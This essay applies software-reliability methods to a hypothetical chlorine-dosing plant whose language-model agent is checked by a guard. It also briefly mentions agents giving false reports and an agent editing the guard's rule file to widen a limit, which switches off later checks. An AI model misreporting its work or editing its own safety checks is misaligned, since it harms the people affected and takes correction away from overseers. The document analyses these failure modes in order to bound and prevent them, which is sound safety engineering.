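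*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a rule for combining two such uncertain estimates: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that A's pfd is below 0.0001, and 90 percent confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 0.0001. The assessor can be 85 percent confident that the system's pfd is below 0.00000001. The product can exceed that value only if at least one claim is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5 + 10 = 15 percent, however the two doubts are related.

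For the pump, suppose the assessor is 95 percent sure that at most one proposal in 10,000 is harmful and 90 percent sure that the guard's probability of imperfection is below 0.001. Leaving aside shared causes, the assessor can then be 85 percent confident that fewer than 0.0088 overdoses a year get past the guard.

As with a claim about a single component, the remaining doubt can dominate the average. Let p be the claimed limit on A's pfd, with doubt a, and let q be the claimed limit on B's probability of imperfection, with doubt b. If a is no larger than b, the system's average pfd is at most

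pq(1 − b) + pb + (1 − p)a.

With p = 0.00001, q = 0.01 and both doubts at 5 percent, Littlewood and Povyakalo get about 0.05, almost all of it from the last term. The two doubts might coincide, and in that case the assessor's statements don't rule out that A always fails and B is certainly flawed. For the pump, a 5 percent chance of that would mean an average of 4,380 overdoses a year.

Nobody would believe such a figure, and the assessor can improve the bound by saying why. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the bound in this example falls from 0.05 to about 0.000005 if the assessor is also certain that A's pfd is no worse than 0.001 and B's probability of imperfection is no worse than 0.1. The assessor could instead estimate each number's average and standard deviation (how widely the plausible values spread). Littlewood and Povyakalo prove that adding one standard deviation to each average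 before multiplying is enough to cover any link between the two estimates. This supports the habit, which they have heard assessors describe, of multiplying deliberately pessimistic figures, and it shows how pessimistic the figures have to be.

### Evidence that a guard has no flaws

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a probability of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 is credible for a very simple component that developers have analysed thoroughly. The evidence would include a formal specification that captures the real safety requirement, a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification, and tests with no failures. One failure would invalidate the claim, and the component would have to be replaced. The value an assessor chooses within the range depends on how much of the component the analysis covered, how complex the design is, and how far the assessor trusts the proof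 tools.

The range is a judgement rather than a measurement. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities, and they cautiously chose 0.01 for their own example. They also point to the good record of aircraft software developed to the strictest levels. That record is consistent with much of the software having no serious flaws, but also with very rare failures.

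A developer's track record cannot easily support such small probabilities of imperfection. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for past projects, a developer needs 98 flawless guards in a row to support a probability of 0.01, and 998 to support 0.001. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that nobody can be certain the earlier products were flawless, only that they passed scrutiny and ran for a long time without trouble. Results for ordinary programs don't support such small probabilities either. In an experiment that Zhao and colleagues use for illustration, only 6 of 27 programs written for the same task passed extensive testing without a failure.

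The best reason to trust the dosing guard is that it is small enough to test exhaustively. If the pump accepts settings in steps of 0.1 litres an hour, there are 401 possible new settings, 401 present settings and two states of the interlock, or 321,602 combinations. An engineer could run the guard's three comparisons on all of them. Bishop and colleagues mention exhaustive testing as a possible way to remove doubt completely, though they think it is very rarely feasible. Doubt would remain about anything outside the comparisons, such as an out-of-date reading of the present setting, a unit conversion mistake, or an error in the list of expected answers. For a guard this small, 0.001 seems defensible, but it would be much harder to defend for a guard that has to interpret terminal commands.

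### Guards that are almost flawless

Random tests are a weak way to show that a guard is perfect, because a guard that fails once in a billion demands will also pass any test of practical length. Zhao and colleagues found that if an assessor starts with only a few limited beliefs, in the worst case even an endless series of successful tests does not raise confidence in perfection.

They therefore ask for less. A component is quasi-perfect if its pfd is below a threshold ε, chosen so small that the component will probably never fail in its working life. If pB now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

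ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The first term is not multiplied by pA because the few failures of a quasi-perfect B might all occur on demands where A also fails.

For a reactor that needs its protection system about twice a year for 50 years, Zhao and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.0001 failures per demand, which gives a 99 percent chance of no failure in 100 demands. The dosing guard would face about 175 harmful proposals in 20 years, so a threshold of one failure in 175,000 demands would give it a 0.1 percent chance of failing in that time.

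Tests can support this weaker claim, but only when they greatly outnumber 1/ε. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the threshold is one in a million and the assessor is initially at least 22 percent sure that the component is perfect. After 100,000 successful tests, the probability that the component is not quasi-perfect may still be as high as 74 percent. After 10 million, it is at most 0.014 percent. By the same formula, an assessor who began 90 percent sure that the dosing guard was flawless would need about 825,000 successful tests to reduce the doubt about quasi-perfection to 0.1 percent. A simulator could run these tests quickly because they involve only the guard, not the language model. Successful tests improve the worst case only if the assessor starts with some belief that the guard is exactly perfect.

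### A yearly rate and a whole working life

With a probability of imperfection of 0.001, the bound on overdoses that get past the dosing guard is

8.76 × 0.001 = 0.0088 a year,

which is 22 times the guard's share of 0.0004. To meet that share, the probability of imperfection would have to be one in 21,900, which is outside the range that Littlewood and Rushby call credible. The operator could instead look for a better model. If at most one in 219,000 proposals were harmful, the share would be met, and at 95 percent confidence that would take about 657,000 clean proposals.

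However, the yearly average combines two very different possibilities, a 99.9 percent chance of no such overdoses and a 0.1 percent chance of up to 8.76 a year. Because a flawless guard never fails, the chance that a flaw ever lets even one harmful proposal past the guard is at most 0.001, however long the guard runs.

Strigini and Povyakalo state the general rule that the probability of operating for any length of time without a failure is at least the probability that the software has no faults. Their example is a system that will face 10,000 demands in its life. The usual way to be 90 percent sure that it will never fail is to show that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 0.00001. Showing a 90 percent probability that the software has no faults gives at least the same assurance, which would still hold if the number of demands doubled or the mix of demands changed.

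Whether the pump meets its target therefore depends on how the target is worded. A target rate of 0.0004 a year gives an expected 0.008 overdoses in 20 years. If the operator cares about the chance of ever having an overdose through a flaw in the guard, that chance is 0.001, which is eight times lower than 0.008. If the operator cares about the expected number of overdoses, the rate is 0.0088 a year, or 0.175 over 20 years, which is 22 times higher than 0.008.

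Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that people would accept a whole-life claim by itself. They consider aircraft software with a 90 percent chance of containing no fault that could cause a catastrophe. They argue that this could meet the regulators' requirement on paper, but that hardly anyone would agree to fly if the remaining 10 percent chance was of software that failed on one flight in 100. People would also want evidence that the software seldom fails even if it is flawed.

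A modest number of tests can provide such evidence. The figure of 0.0088 assumes that a flawed guard passes every harmful proposal, but a guard that bad would fail its first test. Strigini and Povyakalo's method instead assumes the flaw that poses the most risk after a run of successful tests, one frequent enough to matter but rare enough for the tests to have missed it. Suppose the guard correctly blocks eight harmful proposals, drawn at random from those the model actually makes. The worst flaw then passes about one harmful proposal in nine, and the bound drops to 0.00038 overdoses a year, just inside the guard's share. If the guard passes 1,000 such tests, the bound is about 0.000003.

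Eight tests are enough only because the assessor was 99.9 percent sure, before running them, that the guard was flawless. An assessor who was only 90 percent sure would need about 860 tests. One who ruled out a flawless guard would need about 66,000 to be 95 percent confident that the guard passes at most one harmful proposal in 21,900. Even a fairly weak belief that the guard may be flawless therefore greatly reduces the testing needed. All these figures depend on testing with the same mix of harmful proposals that the guard will face, and an attacker can change that mix.

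### Stopping after the first overdose

The expected number of overdoses also falls if the operator takes the agent out of service after the first one. There can then be at most one overdose through a flaw in the guard, so the expected number over the plant's life is at most 0.001 instead of 0.175. This averages at most 0.00005 a year over 20 years, well within the guard's share even without the tests.

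Nearly all of the 0.001 risk could fall in the first year, because a guard that passed everything would let through its first harmful proposal after about six weeks on average. If laboratory results reveal an overdose a month late, a flawed guard could let through an average of 0.73 more before anyone acts. Resuming work with a repaired guard requires a new claim, because the repair may contain its own flaw.

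Stopping is harder to organise when many plants use the same guard. Identical guards at 1,000 plants are either all flawless or all flawed, so the chance that any plant ever has an overdose because of a flaw in the guard is still 0.001. But if the design is flawed and passes every harmful proposal, the plants together will have 8,760 overdoses a year, or one an hour. If an order to stop took a day to reach all the plants, about 24 more overdoses would happen in that time.

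If each plant had a separately designed guard, and the flaws were independent, the average number of overdoses across all the plants would be the same. The chance that at least one guard was flawed would be 63 percent, but the overdoses would probably be confined to one or two plants. A water company with a single plant has no reason to prefer either arrangement. A national regulator might well prefer separate designs, since a country can cope with overdoses at one plant more easily than at a thousand.

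An advantage of identical guards is that every plant's experience is evidence about all of them. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a car model whose safety system has a 50 percent starting probability of being flawless. If all the cars run for a year without a failure, the chance of another year without one is above 80 percent, even in the worst case. With a starting probability of 90 percent, that chance is above 95 percent. It would therefore make sense to install the dosing guard at a few plants first and extend it to the rest after it has blocked some real harmful proposals.

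### Layers that must all hold

Adding a second protection does not always reduce risk in this way. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks for language-model agents, each with its own probability of working. In its example, a carer asks a robot to visit residents in three rooms and bring them water if they need it. One layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the care home's policies. Another checks that the robot has permission to act in its surroundings. The third limits the robot's movements and the force of its arm. Each layer guards against a different danger, so all three have to work. For example, limiting the arm's force does not help if the robot has entered a room during a medical procedure.

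The researchers assign the layers success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, loosely based on published results for similar components. The layers therefore fail with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. If no two ever fail at the same time, these add up to 0.23, and the system is safe with a probability of only 0.77. Without knowing how the failures are related, the researchers can't guarantee a higher probability.

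A strong layer cannot make up for a weak one. If the check on the surroundings falls to 0.75, the guarantee drops to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 lifts it only to 0.73. Bensalem and colleagues suggest that early layers might help later ones by filtering out difficult plans, and they get a guarantee of 0.857 using assumed figures for this effect. They describe their bounds as a target for certification because nobody yet has a sound method for estimating the probabilities from an agent's runs, in which each step depends on earlier ones.

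The same three failure probabilities give very different results if any one layer is enough to prevent harm:

| How the failures overlap | Probability of safety if all three layers must hold | Probability of safety if any one layer is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No two layers fail together | 0.77 | 1 |
| Layers fail independently | 0.787 | 0.9996 |
| Failures overlap as much as possible | 0.90 | 0.95 |

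Positive correlation, the tendency of failures to occur together, helps when all the layers must hold. One failure is enough to make a run unsafe, so concentrating the same number of failures in fewer runs leaves more runs safe. When any one layer is enough to prevent harm, a run is harmful only if every layer fails, and positive correlation makes such runs more common. The probability of harm rises from 0.0004 if failures are independent to 0.05 if they overlap as much as possible, a factor of 125.

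Bensalem and colleagues try to account for correlation by adding the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together to the guarantee of 0.77. They present the result, 0.83, as a lower bound, but this is higher than the 0.826 that their exact calculation gives with the same figures. The sum is too high because it leaves out a correction for runs in which all three layers fail. The 0.77 is a valid lower bound.

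The dosing plant combines both arrangements. An overdose gets past the guard only if the model makes a harmful proposal and the guard allows it, so the operator multiplies the rate of harmful proposals by the fraction the guard allows. But a flaw in the guard, a cause shared with the model, and harm within the rules can each lead to an overdose without the others, so the operator adds their rates. The sum is slightly too high because two of these can happen at once, for example in a storm, and cause only one overdose.

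## Causes that defeat the model and the guard together

The bound on overdoses at the dosing plant includes a term, M1, for mechanisms that the model and the guard share. These mechanisms can lead to a common-cause failure, in which one or more events make separate channels fail at the same time, causing the whole system to fail (Carrone, 2016, *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*).

Carrone's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence in June 1996. Two identical units running identical software measured the rocket's movements. The software came from Ariane 4, a rocket with different requirements, and one calculation produced a number too large for the space reserved for it. The back-up unit shut down, and one 72-millisecond data cycle later the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer then processed the failed unit's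 diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits. A second copy protects against a broken part but not against a design mistake, because both copies contain the mistake.

### The beta factor

The simplest model of such failures uses one number, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of one channel's failures that strike both channels. If each channel has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of p, and either channel is enough to prevent harm, the pair's pfd is approximately

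βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Two independent channels with a pfd of 0.001 each have a joint pfd of 0.000001. If β is 0.1, the joint pfd is about 0.0001, roughly a hundred times higher.

Shared failures also reduce the benefit of better components. If both channels became ten times more reliable, the independent pair would improve by a factor of 100, but the pair with β at 0.1 by only a factor of ten. A third copy would hardly help under the model's assumption that a shared cause makes every copy fail.

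That assumption suits small systems. IGEM, the British gas engineers' institution, applies the basic model to pairs of channels in which either one is enough. Deleuze, Brinzei and Villaume (2014), in *Représentation des défaillances de cause commune d'un système programmé de grande taille*, call the basic model very conservative for systems with dozens of similar parts, such as the controls of a nuclear plant. They instead model two kinds of shock, one that disables every part and one that disables each part with some probability, such as 0.2.

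### Where the values of beta come from

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, estimated β for a digital system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The system has eight identical processors, two in each of four separate divisions. An assessor grades the design under eight headings, including separation, testing and safety culture, from A (poorly defended against common causes) to E (well defended). Each grade is worth a number of points, and β is the total points divided by a constant.

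| Processors that fail together | β for hardware | β for software |
|---|---|---|
| The two in one division | 0.123 | 0.568 |
| All eight | 0.045 | 0.429 |

The software figures are high because the case study assumes that all the processors run the same software. They add up to 0.997, so only about three in 1,000 of a processor's software failures would affect that processor alone.

These numbers come from structured judgement. Bao and colleagues used a scoring method because they had little operating data. Reliability engineers had chosen the original weights for hardware to keep β within the range in the published literature, with a maximum of 0.3. Bao and colleagues changed the weights for software, widened the range to 0.001–0.999, and described the result as preliminary. A small change in one grade can change β substantially. The eight processors scored A+ for separation, and lowering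 that grade to A would raise their software β from 0.429 to 0.568.

Scoring is still better than a bare guess, because other engineers can see each grade and dispute it. Operating records would be better still. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its beta factors for the petroleum industry on operational experience. For AI agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests an incident database like aviation's.

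The scoring table is also too coarse for the dosing plant. Shared causes stay within their allotment of 0.0003 overdoses a year only if at most one harmful proposal in 29,200 comes from a cause that also defeats the guard. The lowest β the software table can produce is 0.001, which would mean 0.0088 overdoses a year, 29 times the allotment. The operator has to look for the individual causes and remove each one or estimate its rate.

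### The Airbus A340 fuel emergency

In the A340 emergency of February 2005, the shared cause was a mistaken idea of what made a computer healthy. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007) is the official British account. The aircraft was flying from Hong Kong to London with 311 people on board. Each engine drew fuel from its own wing tank, and one of two computers refilled those tanks from others in the centre, the outer wings and the tail. Each computer rated its own health from 0 (no reported failures) to 7, and the healthier one took control while the other stood by.

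Crews could expect a fault message from the computers on about half their flights, usually because two processors inside a computer had drifted out of sync, and a reset normally cleared it. Before this flight the crew had to reset both computers at the gate. One reported a fault again soon after take-off, and another reset failed to clear it.

About three hours into the flight, the computer in control lost its outputs. It probably still calculated correctly when to move fuel and when to warn the crew, but its commands no longer reached the pumps, the valves or the warning system. It should have handed control to the other computer. Barnett thinks it kept control because the other computer had rated its own health even lower, although the surviving data could not confirm this. The health scale treated the loss of both data connections to the warning system (level 3 or 4) as less serious than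 a disagreement between the two internal processors (level 5), so a computer could rank as healthier even when it could not send commands. Another processor inside the computer should have cut it off when a warning failed to go out, but a software error prevented this.

A separate unit measured the fuel and could trigger a low-fuel warning. The flight warning computers ignored this warning unless both fuel computers had failed, and one was still sending data. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer could measure the level more accurately. They describe the emergency as essentially a common-cause failure. The same flawed notion of a healthy fuel computer determined both which computer stayed in control and whether the back-up warning was ignored.

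The crew looked at the fuel display six times without noticing the problem. The total was correct, and no procedure required them to check how the fuel was distributed. Nearly eight hours after the transfers stopped, one engine lost power. A second began to fail a few minutes later but recovered when the captain opened valves that let the engines draw on each other's tanks. The aircraft still had more than 25 tonnes of fuel. The crew then moved fuel manually, but the arrows that should have confirmed this depended on the failed computer, so they believed the transfer was not working. They landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

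Bench tests found nothing wrong with either computer. Airbus later wired the low-fuel signals directly to the warning computers, so the warning no longer depended on the fuel computers working properly.

The same mistake could occur at the dosing plant if its control system ignored the chlorine analyser's alarm whenever the agent reported no problems. Agents' reports can be false, as they were in Joo and Kim's trials, so the alarm should take effect whatever the agent or the guard reports.

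### What an agent and its guard can share

The model and the guard can fail together most directly when they share a source of facts. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), each guardrail receives the agent's full context, including its plan and the arguments of the proposed call, so a false value in that context reaches both the agent and the guardrail. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that payment monitors reading the same false record tended to fail together, and that separate records and a fixed rule engine helped. Software that cleans up sensor readings can also be a shared cause. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, that resulted from a poor method of removing spikes from sensor data. Even a guard with a sound rule can fail if its sensing is inadequate. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that,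 in tests, a robot guard with a rule about keeping a distance from people detected those nearby only 24.8 percent of the time.

A mistaken requirement can mislead the model and the guard even if all the sensors work. Suppose the plant's documents give the strength of the chlorine solution as 25 grams a litre, but the supplier starts delivering 50. The model and the guard would then both calculate half the true dose. A similar problem arose at CERN, the European physics laboratory, in 2008, when an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into a tunnel. The flow was well above the worst case that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible, and CERN had to revise its protection (Sakharov, 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*).

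If the model drafts the guard's rules, the same errors may appear in both the rules and the model's proposals. Suppose the rules miss 1 percent of dangerous situations. If those gaps are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the guard should miss about 1 percent of the model's harmful proposals. But a model that fails to account for how the chlorine dose depends on water flow may leave flow out of the rules and then propose the settings that those rules fail to block. An engineer who reviews the draft should therefore start from the ways chlorine can reach a harmful level, because checking only the drafted rules would miss the gap.

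An agent that can write to the rule file can disable every later check with one bad action. Suppose it makes such an edit once in every million proposals, or 0.0876 times a year, and an engineer takes a month to notice. The model makes an average of 0.73 harmful proposals a month, so these edits add 0.064 overdoses a year, more than 200 times the allotment for shared causes. The agent might do this without malice, for example by widening a limit to clear a false block and leaving it that way.

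Shared credentials have a similar effect. If the agent and the guard use the same account to reach the pump, the pump cannot distinguish an approved command from one that bypassed the guard. Shared hosting exposes both programs to the same full disk, wrong clock or crash. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* points out that designers must decide whether a failed guard lets every action through or stops them all. Its own design stops them all, which can be dangerous when an action is urgent. At the dosing plant, a crash that stops both programs leaves the pump at its last setting, and if the water flow then halves, nothing reduces the dose. Sakharov describes a better arrangement at ATLAS, one of CERN's particle detectors, where a dedicated safety system can put equipment into a safe state independently of the routine controls.

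A guard with deterministic rules may still contain a language model. For example, a model might turn the night operator's note about a closed water main into a flow figure for the rules to check. If the agent uses the same model, it may misread the note in the same way, and the rules will then approve a harmful setting based on the wrong figure. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a three-agent system in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as independence would predict, and 57 percent of the errors occurred when the agents agreed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* likewise warns that monitors which are themselves agents have the same limitations as the agents they supervise.

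Documented agent incidents are little help in estimating how often these causes arise. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) lists eleven failures that Shapira and colleagues recorded, including agents obeying people other than their owners, identity spoofing and agent corruption. A spoofed identity could defeat an agent and a guard that both trusted it, but the list does not identify any case in which one cause defeated both an agent and a separate guard.

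### One flow sensor or two

The flow sensor is the easiest shared cause to put a number on. A sensor that reads far too high once in ten years was too unreliable for the plant. Suppose the operator buys a better one that does so once a century, and that one misreading in ten causes an overdose. The rate is

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 overdoses a year.

This is more than three times the 0.0003 allotted to shared causes, and it uses up the target for the whole plant. Even a flawless guard would not help, because it would calculate the dose from the false flow reading.

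Giving the guard its own sensor stops one misreading from affecting both the model and the guard, but the system must also compare the two sensors, because the guard's sensor can fail too. If it reads too high for one week in a century, or one week in about 5,200, the guard may pass every harmful proposal made in that week. At 8.76 harmful proposals a year, this could add 8.76/5,200, or about 0.0017, overdoses a year.

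Suppose the model and the guard both use the lower of the two flow readings, and a disagreement raises an alarm that gets the faulty sensor repaired within a week. One sensor reading too high then does no harm. One reading too low leads to underdosing, which the operator would have to assess separately. An overdose requires both sensors to read too high at once. If their faults are independent, that happens about four times in a million years. Faults that affect both sensors are far more important:

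| Arrangement | Misreadings that affect both | Overdoses a year |
|---|---|---|
| One shared sensor | All | 0.001 |
| Two identical sensors running the same software | 43 percent | 0.00043 |
| Two sensors on different physical principles | 10 percent | 0.0001 |
| Two sensors with no shared faults | None | 0.0000004 |

The 43 percent figure uses Bao and colleagues' software score for all eight processors, and the 10 percent figure is an assumption. Using meters that work on different physical principles helps because different things disturb them. An electromagnetic meter measures the voltage that water produces as it moves through a magnetic field, and dirt on the electrodes can distort the reading. An ultrasonic meter times pulses of sound, which bubbles can disrupt. Both would still read too high if the pipe were only partly full, or if a technician entered the same wrong pipe diameter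 in each. The code that chooses the lower reading is also a new shared component.

The two different sensors account for 0.0001 overdoses a year, which leaves 0.0002 for all other shared causes combined. Measuring a different quantity could also reduce the risk from some of those causes. Littlewood and Rushby note that nuclear plants commonly base their protection on several quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. A chlorine analyser in the outgoing water would detect an overdose whether it came from a false flow reading or from a delivery of solution at double strength.

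### Limits on what an assessor may claim

The operator can estimate only the shared causes that someone has thought of. Assessors in the UK often allow for the rest by setting a claim limit, which is the lowest failure probability they will accept for a system, however good the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby put the usual limit at around 0.0001 or 0.00001 for any system. UK civil nuclear plants have a recommended limit of 0.00001 for common-cause failures.

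A claim limit sets a minimum on the probability of failure that can be claimed for a system. Without one, multiplying the channels' small failure probabilities can give a very low figure that hides doubts about the whole design, such as whether the safety requirements are right. Littlewood and Rushby think assessors could plausibly put the probability of common-cause failure as low as 0.0000001 for a simple pair of channels with little shared equipment. They use 0.00001 in their example to also allow for any link between an assessor's doubts about the two channels.

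Whether the dosing plant can meet its target depends on the limit chosen. Suppose the assessor applies the limit to the guard together with everything it shares with the model. At 8.76 harmful proposals a year, a limit of 0.0001 means the operator cannot claim fewer than 0.00088 overdoses a year from these causes. That leaves only 0.00012 of the target for harm within the rules, which needs an allowance of 0.0003. A limit of 0.00001 lowers the minimum to 0.000088, which leaves ample room. The operator could also meet the target under the 0.0001 limit by using a model that made a tenth as many harmful proposals, since the guard would then face a tenth as many demands.

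One fair objection to a claim limit is that it is a convention. The same round number may apply to a guard with three comparisons and to a system with 100,000 lines of code, and an operator who has already reached the limit gets no credit for removing another shared cause. Littlewood and Rushby accept that their method may be too crude for systems that need extremely low failure rates, though they also suggest that people should be sceptical of claims of such low rates. The A340 is a reason for that scepticism, because an analyst who multiplied the failure rates of its two fuel computers and separate low-fuel warning would have missed the flaw in the rules that connected them.

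## Whether several different guards multiply protection

A dosing guard with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 would let through 0.0088 overdoses a year, 22 times its share of the risk target. The operator might have another team write a second guard and let either guard block a proposal. If the two failed independently, their joint pfd would be 0.000001, and 0.0000088 overdoses a year would get past both. Software engineers hoped for the same benefit from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system compares the results.

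### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check simulated radar reflections against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for a case differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

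Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight failed at once. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 joint failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

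About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as if it is 0. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding, not the specification. A shared education does not explain the overlap either, since the common faults in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

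The Knight and Leveson experiment used one small program written by students, and some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the experiment had done. The original paper concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that the method is useless.

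Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The main shared mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents.

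### Some demands are hard for everyone

Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same demands, even if the teams never communicate, because some demands are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee modelled this mathematically in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) summarises both.

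Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written guard fails on demand x. The average pfd of such guards is E[θ], the mean of θ over all demands. Two separately written guards both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their average joint pfd is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the joint probability of failure on demand (pfd) if the guards failed independently, which is the product of their individual pfds. The variance is zero only if every demand is equally hard for the guards, so in practice the joint pfd is higher than that product.

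Suppose 1 percent of the dosing guard's demands are hard, perhaps because the flow sensor has just restarted. Each guard fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on no others, so its pfd is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. On a hard demand, both guards fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the joint pfd is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a hundred times the 0.000001 expected if the guards failed independently. The pair is still ten times better than one guard, but it would let through 0.00088 overdoses a year, more than twice the guard's share of 0.0004. A third guard of the same kind would reduce the joint pfd by another factor of ten, compared with a factor of a thousand if failures were independent.

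Littlewood and Miller considered guards developed by different methods, A and B, which may find different demands hard. The joint pfd is then

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If guard A failed only after sensor restarts and guard B only during chemical deliveries, and those events never coincided, the joint pfd would be zero. Littlewood and Povyakalo doubt that anyone could be certain that a particular pair has negative covariance.

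If storms are hard for the model as well as for the guards, they will be more common among the model's harmful proposals than in the weather records. If 20 percent of the harmful proposals were hard instead of 1 percent, the pair's joint pfd would be 0.002, which is worse than that of the single guard the operator started with.

### What diversity has delivered

A second version usually helps even when failures are correlated. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) compared results from Knight and Leveson's programs with results from a programming competition that had many thousands of entrants. On average, a diverse pair had a probability of failure on demand ten to a hundred times lower than a single program. For the dosing guard, a tenfold improvement would miss the target share and a hundredfold one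 would meet it, so we can't tell from the average whether a particular pair is good enough.

Averages can also overstate the benefit of majority voting. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs and let the majority decide. The mean number of failures in a million cases fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, though the worst groups still failed 419 times. Most of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for 10,469 failures. Without it, the single programs would have averaged only 173.

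Industrial experience is encouraging but hard to quantify. Littlewood and Rushby report that Airbus flight controls have used diverse software through a vast amount of flying, apparently without a critical failure where diversity was in place. At the Sizewell B reactor, the main shutdown system needs complex software partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts. The hard-wired back-up doesn't use software, so a programming mistake cannot defeat both systems, although a misunderstanding about the reactor could.

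### Betting that failures are "not worse than independent"

Littlewood and Povyakalo describe engineers who needed a probability of failure on demand of 0.000001 for a real protection system with two software channels. The engineers claimed 0.0001 for one channel and 0.01 for the other, and multiplied the two. They argued that both figures were pessimistic enough to cover any modest correlation between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this uses pessimism about each channel to offset optimism about their independence, without measuring either.

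They instead ask the assessor for a probability that the joint pfd is no higher than the product, a condition they call "not worse than independence". Let d be the assessor's doubt about this, and let p_A be the smaller of the two pfds. The pair can never fail more often than its better channel, so in the worst case the joint pfd is p_A whenever the assessor is wrong. The average joint pfd is therefore at most

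(1 − d) × p_A × p_B + d × p_A.

For two dosing guards with pfds of 0.001 and a doubt of 10 percent, the bound is about 0.0001, or 0.00088 overdoses a year. Testing the pair together lowers the bound, because a badly correlated pair would probably have failed jointly during the test. After 2,000 demands without a joint failure, the bound falls to 0.000021, or 0.00018 overdoses a year, which is within the guard's share. The plant would take 228 years to produce 2,000 demands, so the operator would need a simulator.

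The number of clean tests needed depends heavily on the assessor's initial doubt that the pair of guards is "not worse than independence", meaning that they fail together no more often than independent guards would. If the guards have probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) of 0.0001 and 0.001, an assessor with 10 percent doubt needs 43,667 clean tests to support a joint pfd of 0.000001, while one with 1 percent doubt needs 1,055. Littlewood and Povyakalo found only one set of data that might justify a figure for this doubt. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, statistical tests did not reject "not worse than independence" for 139 of 162 pairs, which suggests a doubt of 14 percent.

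That estimate is probably too generous. Of the 162 possible pairs with one program from each university, 72 include a program that never failed, so they could not have shown any correlation. In the other 90 pairs, both programs failed at least once, and 23 of those pairs, about a quarter, failed together more often than independence would predict.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rates are extremely low. An engineer who ran enough tests to observe such rare joint failures of two guards would already have measured the pair's reliability and would no longer need the assumption.

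A record of each guard's separate failures helps bound the probability that they fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, give an example of two channels with known probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) of 0.001 and 0.0005, tested on 10,000 demands. Before the test, the assessor considers every joint pfd from 0 to 0.0005 equally likely. If the log shows only that the channels never failed together, the assessor can be 95 percent sure that the joint pfd is below 0.00029. If it also shows that one channel failed ten times and the other five times, the bound drops to 0.00018.

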